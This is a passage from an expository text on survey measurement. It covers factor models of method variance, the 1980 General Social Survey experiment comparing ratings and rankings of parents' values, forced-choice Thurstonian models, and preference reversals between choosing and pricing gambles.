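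The two most useful predictors were a question's topic and its basic concept, such as whether it asks for an evaluation or a feeling. The number of categories and the order of the labels also mattered, but no layout feature was among the top 15. Felderer and colleagues warn against reading the predictors as causes, since the experiments varied only some of them. Poses and colleagues note that the previous version of the tool did not account for whether a scale was agree-disagree or item-specific.

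### Competing factor models

Substituting the second equation of the true-score model into the first gives a factor model:

Yᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼFᵢ + bᵢⱼMⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here a = rv and b = rm are the weights of the trait and the format. In its general form, the correlated-traits, correlated-methods model, traits may correlate with one another and so may formats, but traits and formats may not correlate with each other. For two different answers, to question i in format j and question k in format l, it predicts the covariance

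aᵢⱼaₖₗφᵢₖ + bᵢⱼbₖₗψⱼₗ

where φ is the correlation between the two traits and ψ the correlation between the two formats, each equal to 1 when the trait or format is the same. A researcher can only estimate the unknowns if the data supply at least as many variances and covariances.

| | Three traits, three formats | Three traits, two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Trait weights | 9 | 6 |
| Format weights | 9 | 6 |
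| Correlations between traits | 3 | 3 |
| Correlations between formats | 3 | 1 |
| Error variances | 9 | 6 |
| Total unknowns | 33 | 22 |
| Variances and covariances in the data | 45 | 21 |

Two formats are not enough, so the survey's split-ballot design uses three formats and a simpler model. The design splits respondents into two groups, and nobody answers in both the second and the third format, which yields 36 of the 45 variances and covariances. Saris and colleagues start by assuming that the formats are uncorrelated and that each format affects all three questions equally, which leaves 24 unknowns.

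The correlated-uniqueness model has no format factors. It uses only

Yᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼFᵢ + uᵢⱼ

and lets the leftover parts u correlate when they belong to the same format. Three traits in three formats then need 30 unknowns. Three traits in two formats need 21, exactly as many as the data supply, yet the model still has no unique solution. Between two formats, the data determine only the product of the trait weights. If a trait has a weight of .6 in both ratings and comparisons, the predicted covariance between them is .36, but weights of .9 and .4 give .36 as well. The trait would then account for 36 percent of the variance in each format, or for 81 percent in ratings and 16 percent in comparisons. Asking people twice in each format would reveal the random error and still not settle the matter. A dataset that contains only ratings and pairwise comparisons therefore needs some further assumption.

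Eid (2000), in *A multitrait-multimethod model with minimal assumptions*, supplies one by choosing a reference format, here format 1, and dropping its format factor:

Yᵢ₁ = aᵢ₁Fᵢ + eᵢ₁

Yᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼFᵢ + bᵢⱼMⱼ + eᵢⱼ for every other format j

F is, by definition, whatever the reference format measures reliably, and M is the part of the answers in another format that F can't predict. M therefore can't correlate with the trait it was separated from. With three traits and two formats, the model has only 18 unknowns, and it has a solution as long as the traits correlate with one another.

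The drawback is that the trait now includes the reference format's effect. In the invented measure, the trait accounts for 50 percent of the variance in both ratings and comparisons, the format for 20 percent and random error for 30 percent. If ratings are the reference, the "trait" accounts for 70 percent of the variance in ratings, and the format for none. The "trait" then predicts .50²/.70, or about 36 percent, of the variance in comparisons. The rest of the nonrandom variance in comparisons, about 34 percent of the total, counts as a format effect. If comparisons are the reference, the figures are swapped. Using one format as the reference makes sense if there is a reason to trust it more, but that reason has to come from outside the data. Saris and colleagues decided against the model because it does not estimate a format effect for all three formats.

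### Why estimation fails anyway

The general model often fails even when there are more than enough data to estimate its unknowns. The software may not find a solution, or may find an impossible one, such as a negative variance. In 1991, Marsh and Bailey fitted both models to 255 matrices of real data and got a usable solution for 24 percent with the general model and 99 percent with the correlated-uniqueness model. On simulated data, the figures were 22 and 96 percent. Marsh and colleagues add that the general model fails even on data simulated to fit it, and that experts still don't agree on which model to use.

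A set of job performance ratings shows what goes wrong. King, Hunter and Schmidt analysed ratings by five raters on four aspects of performance, and Schmitt and Stults give the average correlations: .42 for the same aspect and different raters, .52 for the same rater and different aspects, and .29 when both differ. The raters take the place of formats here. Suppose that all the trait weights are equal and all the rater weights are equal. These two accounts then predict the same three correlations:

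| | Raters' general tendencies are unrelated | Aspects of performance are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Trait's share of variance | .42 | .13 |
| Rater's share of variance | .23 | .52 |
| Correlation between aspects | .69 | 0 |
| Correlation between raters' tendencies | 0 | .56 |

The .29 is consistent with people who are good at one part of a job tending to be good at the others, or with raters sharing a general impression of each employee that is unrelated to the separate aspects. Many explanations in between also fit. Real weights are never exactly equal, so a unique solution usually exists in theory, but it depends on small differences between weights that random error can easily obscure.

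Models that don't allow formats to correlate avoid the failure by assuming the first account. If the formats share something, such as a tendency to please the interviewer, their trait estimates include it. Saris and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Scherpenzeel, who found that correlations between formats usually make little difference to the quality estimates. In the performance ratings, however, these correlations would make a very large difference.

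Split-ballot data have an extra weakness, because with two groups one pair of formats has no correlations. *The split-ballot multitrait-multimethod approach* (2011) found in simulations that three groups work better, since some people then answer in both formats of every pair. The European Social Survey (2023) reports adopting the full three-group design after a pilot study for its eighth round. Zavala Rojas (2018) notes that the problems disappear with 20,000 cases, which few surveys can afford, and recommends Bayesian estimation, which adds prior assumptions about plausible values. Poses and colleagues cite later simulations in which pooling the countries worked even better.

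### How large method variance is

Estimates of method variance differ widely. For the survey's main questions, Poses and colleagues found an average reliability of .74 and an average quality of .65. The difference, about 9 percent of the variance, is due to the format. They attribute around a third of measurement error to the format, although 9 of the 35 percentage points of error is closer to a quarter. The averages in the seven meta-analyses described earlier, which include Cote and Buckley's, were 24 percent for the method and 41 percent for the trait. Podsakoff and colleagues regard method variance as a serious threat to studies that use a single method. The psychologist Paul Spector argued in 2006 that the problem was overstated, because a method that inflated every correlation would make all the scales in a questionnaire correlate, and many don't.

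The factor model helps to judge this dispute. If two questions share a format and each has average values, their observed correlation is the quality times the true correlation ρ, plus the format's share:

- with the survey's averages, .65ρ + .09
- with the meta-analytic averages, .41ρ + .24

Random error lowers the observed correlation between two traits, and a shared answer format raises it. With the survey's averages, two unrelated traits would correlate at .09, which is easy to miss, and any true correlation above about .26 would look smaller than it is. With the meta-analytic averages, unrelated traits would correlate at .24, and true correlations would look smaller than they are only above about .41. Spector's observation fits .09 better than .24, but it is also compatible with large effects in particular formats, such as the agree-disagree scales for immigration.

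Some of the gap also comes from differences between raters, which the meta-analyses count as method variance. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that these differences are not bias, because a supervisor and a subordinate see different behaviour and can both be right about the same manager. They analysed ratings of 520 managers by a supervisor, a peer, a subordinate and the managers themselves. Ratings of different aspects by the same person correlated .81 on average, and ratings of the same aspect by different people correlated .18. In their factor model, the average weight was .89 for the source of the rating and .265 for the aspect of performance. The source therefore accounted for about 79 percent of the variance, which the usual reading would count as bias, and the aspect for about 7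 percent.

If a source factor is only bias, it should be unrelated to independent evidence of competence. Among 261 Air Force mechanics, 8 of 16 correlations between source factors and measures such as mechanical aptitude, job knowledge and experience were significant and in the predicted direction, and a study of 1,017 others largely repeated the result. In a business school programme, the factor for subordinates was most closely related to measures of leadership, and the factor for peers to interpersonal skills. These findings count against the view that source factors are only bias, but they don't show that the factors mostly reflect performance, since half of the 16 correlations failed the test. Lance and colleagues describe the effects as "at least partly performance-based."

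The argument doesn't carry over directly to answer formats. Lance and colleagues distinguish measurement techniques, such as item formats, from sources, such as different raters. A supervisor and a subordinate have different information about a manager, whereas someone who rates two chatbot answers and then compares them works from the same text both times, even if the comparison makes her notice more in it. The test would still work for formats. If the part of people's choices that their ratings can't predict were related to an outside measure, such as whether an answer solved the user's problem, a developer would have a reason to keep that part.

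## Parents' values rated and ranked in the 1980 General Social Survey

From the late 1950s, the sociologist Melvin Kohn asked parents which qualities they most wanted in a child. He found that working-class parents put more weight on obedience, good manners and cleanliness, and middle-class parents on responsibility, self-control and an interest in how and why things happen. He called the first set of qualities conformity and the second self-direction, and concluded that they lie at opposite ends of one dimension. But his evidence came from rankings, in which a parent who moves one quality up has to move another down, so the format alone could have produced the opposition.

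The 1980 General Social Survey, a national interview survey of American adults, included an experiment comparing ratings and rankings of qualities valued in children. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that the two methods put the qualities in a similar average order but differ in the structure behind the answers. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working report on the same experiment, gives detailed results for the 973 parents in the sample.

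Each respondent was randomly given one of three forms, all listing the same 13 qualities. On two of the forms, people chose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. These two forms differed only in using "he" or "a child", and the wording had almost no effect, so the working report combines them. On the third form, people rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Among the parents, 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them.

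### The same order from different people

| Quality | Place by average ranking | Place by average rating | Ranked in top three | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 2 | 2 | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 3 | 3 | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Responsible | 4 | 4 (tied) | 34.2% | 38.1% |
| Good manners | 6 | 7 | 24.5% | 29.6% |
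| Self-control | 7 | 6 | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Interested in how and why | 11 | 9 | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Neat and clean | 12 | 11 | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acts like a boy (or a girl) | 13 | 13 | 3.4% | 24.8% |

The rank correlation between the two average orders is .966 over all 13 qualities, so a researcher who only wanted to know what American parents valued most in 1980 could have used either format. The formats agree less when one counts top answers instead of averaging. More raters called obedience extremely important than said the same of good sense, while more rankers put good sense in their top three. The ratings also separate the qualities less. The average rater called between four and five of them extremely important, and nearly a quarter of raters said this of even the least popular quality.

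Earlier studies with Rokeach's Value Survey, a list of general values such as freedom and honesty, had found the same pattern. According to the working report, the average order of the values was similar whether people rated or ranked them, but each individual's two orders were much less similar, mainly because ratings allow ties.

### One dimension or two

Parents' answers followed quite different patterns in the two formats. In the rankings, a single factor had obedience, manners and cleanliness at one end and good sense, responsibility and curiosity at the other, as Kohn had found. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively. They formed two factors, again recognisable as conformity and self-direction, but these correlated with each other at .678. Taken at face value, the ratings mean that parents who care more about obedience also care more about curiosity.

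The working report compares the formats by splitting the two rating factors into a weighted sum and a weighted difference. It treats the sum as a general tendency to rate things high and the difference as the contrast between self-direction and conformity. The two standardised factors correlate at .678, so the sum accounts for 84 percent of their combined variance. The contrast, which dominates the rankings, accounts for the other 16 percent.

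Occupational prestige, education, income, race and religion together explained 44 percent of the variance in the ranked dimension and 27 percent in the rated contrast. Education was the strongest predictor in both, with standardised coefficients of .50 and .37. Compared with people outside the two main Christian groups, Protestants valued self-direction less in the rankings (−.16) and more in the ratings (.13), though the second figure could easily be due to chance. In the working report, the better prediction counts in favour of rankings. However, the ranked dimension is not a very secure standard, because the one-factor model fitted the rankings poorly, with a fit index of .66, where values above .8 count as good.

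The published article came to the same broad conclusions but used a different model for the ratings. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) describes this model as adding a third factor that affects all 13 ratings equally and is unrelated to either value. The factor represents each person's general tendency to rate high or low. When the model was fitted to all 468 people who had rated the qualities, including those without children, self-direction and conformity correlated at −.12. Some of the change from .678 may come from the different sample, but most of it probably comes from the new factor. Whether the two values correlate positively or slightly negatively in parents' ratings depends on whether the analyst treats a general tendency to rate high as part of the values or as part of the format.

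### Why ratings correlate too much and ranks too little

Suppose a rating is the sum of how much a parent values a quality and a habit of rating everything high or low. If two values have equal variance and a true correlation of ρ, and the habit is unrelated to them and has h times the variance of either value, the two ratings correlate at

(ρ + h) / (1 + h)

If ρ is −.12, a habit that varies as much as the values (h = 1) raises the correlation to .44. The habit would have to vary two and a half times as much as the values to raise it to .68. That seems like a lot for a habit, so some parents may really care more than others about all 13 qualities. Adding a general factor to the model removes these real differences along with the habit.

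Ranks have the opposite problem. They are ipsative data, meaning that every person's scores sum to the same total. Suppose there are k items, each with variance σ², and an average correlation of r̄ between them. Since the total never varies, its variance is zero:

kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0

so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

When everyone's scores add up to the same total and the items have equal variances, the average correlation between k items is −1/(k − 1), whatever people value. That is −1 with two items, −.33 with four and −.08 with 13. If the variances differ, the fixed total determines the average covariance instead, and the formula is only approximate. The formula also applies to the survey's shortened ranking, which gives 5 points to one quality, 4 to two, 3 to seven, 2 to two and 1 to one, for a total of 39.

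An average correlation of −.08 can conceal much stronger ones. Suppose 12 items fall into two groups of six, and the items within each group correlate at .20. Each item's covariances with everything on the list, itself included, must sum to zero, so the correlations between the groups have to average −.33. The two groups' total scores correlate at exactly −1 because they always add up to the same number. Kohn's list includes qualities, such as honesty, that don't clearly belong to either group, so his totals were slightly less constrained.

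In 1980, Jackson and Alwin published a factor model that accounts for the fixed total. The weights of any factor in this model must sum to zero, so every factor has some items at one end and some at the other. The ranking format therefore guaranteed some opposition between items in the parents' answers, but it did not determine that obedience, manners and cleanliness would fall at the same end, or that well-educated parents would favor the items at the other end.

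Neither ratings nor rankings alone can show whether self-direction and conformity really conflict. A parent who gives curiosity a 5 and obedience a 4 ranks them the same way as one who gives them a 3 and a 2. Their ratings differ, but the second parent may either care less about both or give high scores less readily. Subtracting each person's average rating, as some researchers recommend, removes this ambiguity but also removes any real difference in how much parents care about the traits overall. The adjusted ratings sum to zero for everyone, so they have the same forced negative correlations as ranks.

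Rankings can't distinguish parents whom education has led to value obedience less from parents whom it has led to value curiosity more. A parent who values obedience less than other parents do will rank curiosity higher, even if she values curiosity no more than they do. In the ratings, with the third factor in the model, education was strongly linked to conformity, with a coefficient of about .48, and weakly linked to self-direction, at about .15. The printed signs contradict Krosnick and Alwin's interpretation that educated people value conformity less and self-direction more, but they would fit if the analysis had used low numbers for high importance.

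Each parent either ranked or rated the values, so researchers cannot correlate parents' rankings with their own ratings. The European Social Survey experiments could estimate how much the format contributed to an answer because people answered twice. The 1980 experiment can compare only the patterns in two groups, which could look alike even if many parents would have changed position relative to other parents under the other format.

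### Leaving out people who rate everything alike

Krosnick and Alwin thought laziness might explain much of the gap between the formats. They called it "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a satisfactory answer when the best one takes too much effort. A person rating 13 good qualities can satisfice by calling them all very important.

Of the 468 raters, 9.8 percent gave all 13 qualities the same score, and 42 percent gave the same score to at least nine. People with less education distinguished less between qualities. The average variance of a person's ratings rose from .32 among those who had not finished high school to .63 among college graduates, and the average rating fell from 4.21 to 4.00. Parents distinguished between qualities no better than other people did, although they should have been more willing to think about what a child needs.

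If undiscriminating raters hid the conflict between the values, leaving them out should make it visible. Krosnick and Alwin removed them in stages.

| People removed | Raters left | Correlation between self-direction and conformity | Education and self-direction | Education and conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −.12 | .15 | .48 |
| All 13 rated the same | 90% | −.12 | .22 | .48 |
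| 12 or more the same | 85% | −.23 | .23 | .50 |
| 11 or more the same | 79% | −.27 | .27 | .49 |
| 10 or more the same | 70% | −.35 | .28 | .49 |
| 9 or more the same | 58% | −.43 | .31 | .49 |
| 8 or more the same | under 58% | −.47 | .35 | .50 |

The last two columns give the absolute sizes of the education effects. The results move steadily towards those of the rankings. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988), the published version of this test, concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values. The hypothesis is that correlations between values, and between values and other things, should stay the same when the format changes. Krosnick and Alwin considered it wrong for the full sample and roughly right once the undiscriminating raters were removed.

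The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Removing the people who most obviously satisficed, those who gave all 13 qualities the same rating, left the correlation between the values at −.12. The large changes came from removing people who had distinguished between some of the qualities, and the strongest result excludes more than 40% of raters.

The selection could also produce such a trend by itself. If two values are unrelated and half of parents rate each one high, then a quarter rate both high, a quarter rate both low, and half rate one high and the other low. Removing everyone who rates the two alike leaves only the parents who rate them differently, and the correlation drops from 0 to −1. With 13 qualities the effect would be weaker but in the same direction, since a parent who prizes both obedience and curiosity tends to give many identical scores. Krosnick and Alwin checked that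 the variances of the value factors did not change as the sample shrank, which rules out one statistical artifact but not this one.

Hino and Imai (2008) raise a related objection in *Ranking vs. Rating*. Some people may rate everything equally after careful thought, so deleting everyone who gives equal ratings overcorrects.

Respondents can also satisfice when ranking, by choosing something near the top of the list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, examined this with a version of the parental values question in the 1984 survey. They thought it harmed conclusions less than undiscriminating ratings do. But good manners comes first on the list of qualities, and interest in how and why things happen comes twelfth. If people with less education choose early items more often, the list order would strengthen the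 link between education and self-direction in the rankings. Some of the 44 percent could therefore also be due to the format.

### Which format predicts attitudes better

Supporters of rating and supporters of ranking can each appeal to a definition of values. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) traces ratings to the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who defined values as conceptions of what is desirable, and rankings to Rokeach, who thought of a value as a belief that one way of living is preferable to another. A parent may hold two values strongly and equally under Kluckhohn's definition, so a tie between them is information. Rokeach's definition makes the same tie a failure to answer, because the parent has told the researcher little until she puts one value first.

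Testing which format better predicts something else avoids an argument about definitions. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same participants rank and rate 42 values. The participants also gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged how ethically acceptable 74 kinds of behaviour were. Before looking at the correlations, the researchers picked 18 pairs of values and attitudes that should correlate. They added 18 dishonest acts that people who value honesty should condemn, which made 36 tests for each format.

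Ratings predicted better than rankings overall. Maio and colleagues also split the participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to predict better in the low and middle groups, whereas rankings should have been most useful in the low group if similar ratings were hiding real preferences. A likely reason is that many of these people cared about several values about equally, so a forced order added arbitrary distinctions.

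The result doesn't show whether rating or ranking works better for 13 qualities. Ranking 42 values takes a long time, and fatigue may have made the rankings less accurate. If the participants also gave their attitudes and ethical judgments on rating scales, some of the ratings' advantage could come from the shared format, as Campbell and Fiske warned. The 1980 comparison used education and income, which don't share that format, and rankings did better. The two studies also related values to different things. Social background may mainly predict which of two values a person puts first, while disapproval of a dishonest act may depend on how much the person cares about honesty in absolute terms.

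Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, tested whether people's rankings of values reflect anything beyond being asked to rank them. An internet survey of 1,000 Americans in 2006 asked about freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order. Before that autumn's election, people saw every set of three values and picked the most and least important in each set. Every pair of values appeared together three times, so Jacoby could see how often people repeated a choice and which value they usually preferred. After the election, they ranked all five.

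Of the 812 people who completed the sets of three, about 70 percent made fully transitive choices. If they usually chose freedom over equality and equality over order, for example, they also usually chose freedom over order. If independent coin tosses had decided the ten pairs, 12 percent of people would have had transitive choices. No one made the same choice all three times for all ten pairs. The median correlation between a person's choices and their later ranking was .70. The correlation was negative for 12 percent of people, which Jacoby suspected was due more to random error than to changes of mind.

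The rankings also predicted political views slightly better than the choices did, explaining 34.5 percent of the variance in party identification, compared with 22.6 percent for the choices. Equality clearly mattered only when values were measured by choices, and freedom only when they were measured by rankings. Both formats force people to choose between values, so neither lenient rating nor a fixed total explains the difference, and Jacoby had no explanation for it either.

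### Ranking first and rating afterwards

A compromise is to have people rank the values, or at least pick the most and least important, before rating them all. Ranking or picking makes them compare the values, and rating still lets them give two values the same score. In experiments with lists of personal values, both versions produced more varied ratings than rating alone, with fewer scores at the top of the scale. In one study, though, ranking first worked for college students but not for their parents.

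The order of the rating and ranking tasks changes the answers. Moors and colleagues cite a 1975 Israeli study in which ratings were consistently lower after a ranking, and a 2011 study in which people gave more varied ratings if they had ranked first. Both formats were also more reliable when the ranking came first. More varied ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since people may exaggerate small differences to match the ranking they just gave. Researchers who want two independent measurements have to keep the tasks separate.

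Moors and colleagues had 5,490 members of a Dutch internet panel answer questions about 17 aspects of a job twice, at least two months apart. Some people ranked the aspects both times, some rated them both times, and the rest did one and then the other. When ranking, they chose the three most important aspects and the least important one.

Moors and colleagues' statistical model estimates each person's general level of rating and groups people by which items they rate above or below that level. In both formats and on both occasions, they found one class of people who favoured intrinsic rewards, such as interesting work and the chance to use initiative, and another who favoured extrinsic ones, such as pay and good hours. The ratings also showed a third class, who hardly distinguished between the items. Many people showed a similar preference in both formats, a kind of individual agreement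 that the 1980 experiment could not test. People also tended to pick early items when ranking but not when rating.

They do not call the general level a bias, because people who love their work may honestly consider all 17 aspects important. The model sets this level aside so that the ratings can be compared with ranks, but it does not determine how much of the level is real.

### Recovering absolute levels from choices

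Hino and Imai used data from Japan to try to separate people's values from the effects of rating and ranking. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had asked people to rank goals for their country and found a single dimension, with materialist goals, such as a stable economy and order, at one end and post-materialist goals, such as free speech and more say in government, at the other. Hino and Imai had a random half of a sample rank 12 such goals and the other half rate them. Without corrections, the rankings mostly reproduced Inglehart's dimension, while people who rated one goal higher tended to rate all the others higher too.

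For the ratings, they added a general factor like Alwin and Krosnick's. For the rankings, they used a model that treats each rank as a hidden rating minus the person's average hidden rating, and estimates how the hidden ratings relate to one another. After these corrections, materialism and post-materialism correlated positively, at .42 in the rankings and .79 in the ratings. On this evidence, people who want a stable economy tend to want free speech too, and the apparent conflict between these values comes from the ranking format.

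The correlation of .42 is not very firm. Many people gave contradictory rankings, and the analysis kept 522 that met a set of consistency rules. The correlation fell to .26 with Inglehart's own scoring. Hino and Imai also had to fix the error variance of one goal because the first estimate was negative, a common problem with the general factor model for traits and formats. The corrections gave the two formats the same sign, but .42 is still far from .79.

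In 2011, Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a model that explains when data recording only which of two things someone prefers can reveal how much she values each. They designed it for forced-choice questionnaires, in which a person picks the statement that fits her best from a small set. Traditional scoring gives a point to the trait behind each chosen statement, so everybody gets the same total, which makes the scores ipsative.

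In their model, each statement has a hidden appeal, or utility, for each person:

uᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθ + eᵢ

Here μᵢ is the statement's general popularity, θ the person's level on the trait it expresses, λᵢ how strongly and in which direction the trait affects its appeal, and eᵢ random error with variance ψᵢ². The person picks the statement with the higher utility. If statement i expresses trait 1 and statement k expresses trait 2, the probability that she picks i is

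Φ[(μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢθ₁ − λₖθ₂) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one and scores that depend on the person's traits. Psychologists call it a Thurstonian model after L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the normal version for comparisons in 1927.

An invented example shows what the weights λ do. Let θ₁ be how much a parent values self-direction and θ₂ how much she values conformity, both with an average of 0. She chooses between "A child should ask questions" and "A child should do as it is told". The two statements are equally popular, each has a weight of .8, and the denominator is 1, so the probability of picking the first is Φ[.8(θ₁ − θ₂)]. A parent at +1 on both values and a parent at −1 on both would each pick it half the time, so adding more pairs like this one would not help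 tell them apart.

If the second statement is instead "A child need not follow every rule", which has a weight of −.8 on conformity, the probability of picking the first becomes Φ[.8(θ₁ + θ₂)]. The parent who values both picks it 95 percent of the time, and the parent who values neither picks it 5 percent of the time. The original pair measures the difference between the two values and the new pair measures their sum, so together they determine the level of each value. With answers from enough parents, a researcher could also estimate how the two values correlate, which neither form in the 1980 survey could show.

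Weights of the same sign but different sizes also help, but less. With weights of .8 and .4, the two parents pick the first statement 66 and 34 percent of the time. Hino and Imai's correction relies on these differences in size, because every goal on Inglehart's list is something people want. When the weights are nearly equal, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in the levels.

A questionnaire with many traits needs fewer mixed pairs. Forced choices that measure only differences between traits lose the person's average over all traits. If the k traits are unrelated, that average accounts for 1/k of the variance, which is half with two traits and about 3 percent with 30. A person's relative scores on 30 unrelated traits are therefore close to their absolute scores. The loss is larger if the traits are positively correlated.

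Employers use forced-choice questionnaires because applicants can't claim every virtue at once, as they can on a rating scale. This protection against faking works best when the statements in a set sound equally good. But sets that mix positive and negative weights, which reveal absolute levels most clearly, tend to contain a statement that sounds better than the rest. An applicant choosing between "I finish what I start" and "I lose my temper easily" knows which one to pick, so the choice reveals little about either trait. A short questionnaire for job applicants therefore has to give up some accuracy about levels or some resistance to faking. Parents in an anonymous survey have less reason to fake, although most would probably still hesitate to say that a child need not be honest.

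The model also assumes that a statement's utility and its weight on the trait do not depend on which statements appear beside it. If a parent cares less about obedience when she sees it next to curiosity than when she considers it alone, the model will still produce an absolute level for each value. Those levels would describe what she values when she compares, and her ratings could differ from them even if she used the rating scale perfectly.

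## Gambles that people choose one way and price another

In the 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to judge gambles in different ways. People paid most attention to the chances of winning when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive they were, but to the amounts of money when they named a price for a gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that, for some pairs of gambles, the same person would therefore choose one and put a higher price on the other.

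Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs like the following one.

| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they priced each bet on its own. In two of the three experiments they imagined owning the bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for, and in the other they named the highest price they would pay. Only the 14 people in the last experiment played for real money. They also received long individual instructions and answered everything three times, and only their final answers counted.

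| Experiment | Of those who chose the P bet, share who priced the $ bet higher | Of those who chose the $ bet, share who priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 people, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 people, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 people, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

The percentages pool all the choices in each experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for everything else, usually by too little. A 99 percent chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33 percent chance of $16 needs a lot. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the average payoff for P bets and $3.56 above it for $ bets. The buying prices in the second experiment were lower, especially for $ bets, which would explain why it had fewer reversals.

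### Random answers or different criteria

The gap between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first experiment, people priced the $ bet higher 88 percent of the time. If they had priced the bets that way but chosen between them by tossing a coin, the two rates would have been 88 and 12 percent, fairly close to the observed 83 and 6.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have the same true preferences in both tasks but sometimes report the opposite by mistake. Let p be the share of true preferences for the P bet. Let a and d be the shares of answers in which choice and price both favour the P bet or both favour the $ bet, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies

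p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can't be more than .25, but the right side is .29, .27 and .30 in the three experiments, so the model fails by a small margin.

The second experiment provides better evidence because its 49 pairs of bets varied in how much people could win and lose. People chose the P bet 73 percent of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time when the P bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two possible wins correlated .55 with the number of people who priced the $ bet higher and −.03 with the number who chose the P bet. Random choices would not depend on the losses like this. People weighted the same attributes differently in the two formats, which is the format-by-attribute interaction described in the first section.

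Some people also reversed their preferences consistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview transcript in which a student chose a P bet over a $ bet three times out of three. He priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. A trader could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet.

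Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in the last experiment and pressed them to remove such inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing how a trader could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. One participant explained that the value of the $ bet on its own had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something."

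### Attempts to make the reversals go away

If people's preferences depend on how they express them, those preferences conflict with the usual economic theory of choice. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They tested explanations that would have left the theory intact, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' suspicion of psychologists.

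People who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher in 56 percent of cases when they were paid a flat fee, and in 70 percent when their answers affected their winnings. But people with incentives also chose the P bet less often (36 percent of the time, compared with 48), so this kind of reversal occurred in about a quarter of all pairs either way. Incentives didn't remove the effect, but it is doubtful that they strengthened it, although many people have concluded that they did.

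Experience with gambling did not eliminate the reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found reversals, including for bets that lose money on average.

A reversal can arise because a person's prices don't match her choices or because her choices themselves are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these cases in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by having people also choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3.80 and the $ bet at $6. She then chooses between each bet and $4.50. If she prefers the $ bet to the cash and the cash to the P bet, her choices are circular. If she prefers the cash to both bets, her choices are consistent, and they imply that she priced the $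 bet too high.

| Cause of the reversal | Share of reversals that the test could classify |
|---|---|
| Price of the $ bet too high | 65.5% |
| Price of the $ bet too high and price of the P bet too low | 18.4% |
| Price of the P bet too low | 6.1% |
| Circular choices | 10.0% |

Most reversals therefore come from pricing the $ bet too high. But "too high" here means too high relative to people's choices, so the test cannot show that choices reveal what people want and prices do not.

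The experiment also answered critics who had pointed out that the usual way to encourage honest selling prices works only if people follow expected utility theory, which many do not. In that method, researchers draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. Tversky and his colleagues instead used the prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, and people still reversed their preferences.

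### Weights that depend on the question

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed as a general explanation that how much an attribute counts depends on the kind of answer people have to give. In one of their problems, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the government can adopt one of two safety programmes.

| | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
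|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Of the people who chose a programme, 67 percent picked X. Others saw the same table with a number missing, for example the cost of X, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who writes $40 million should prefer Y when X actually costs $55 million. By this standard, only 4 percent of this second group preferred X.

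A single changed weight is enough to produce this result. Suppose a person scores a programme as

score = v × lives saved − cost in millions

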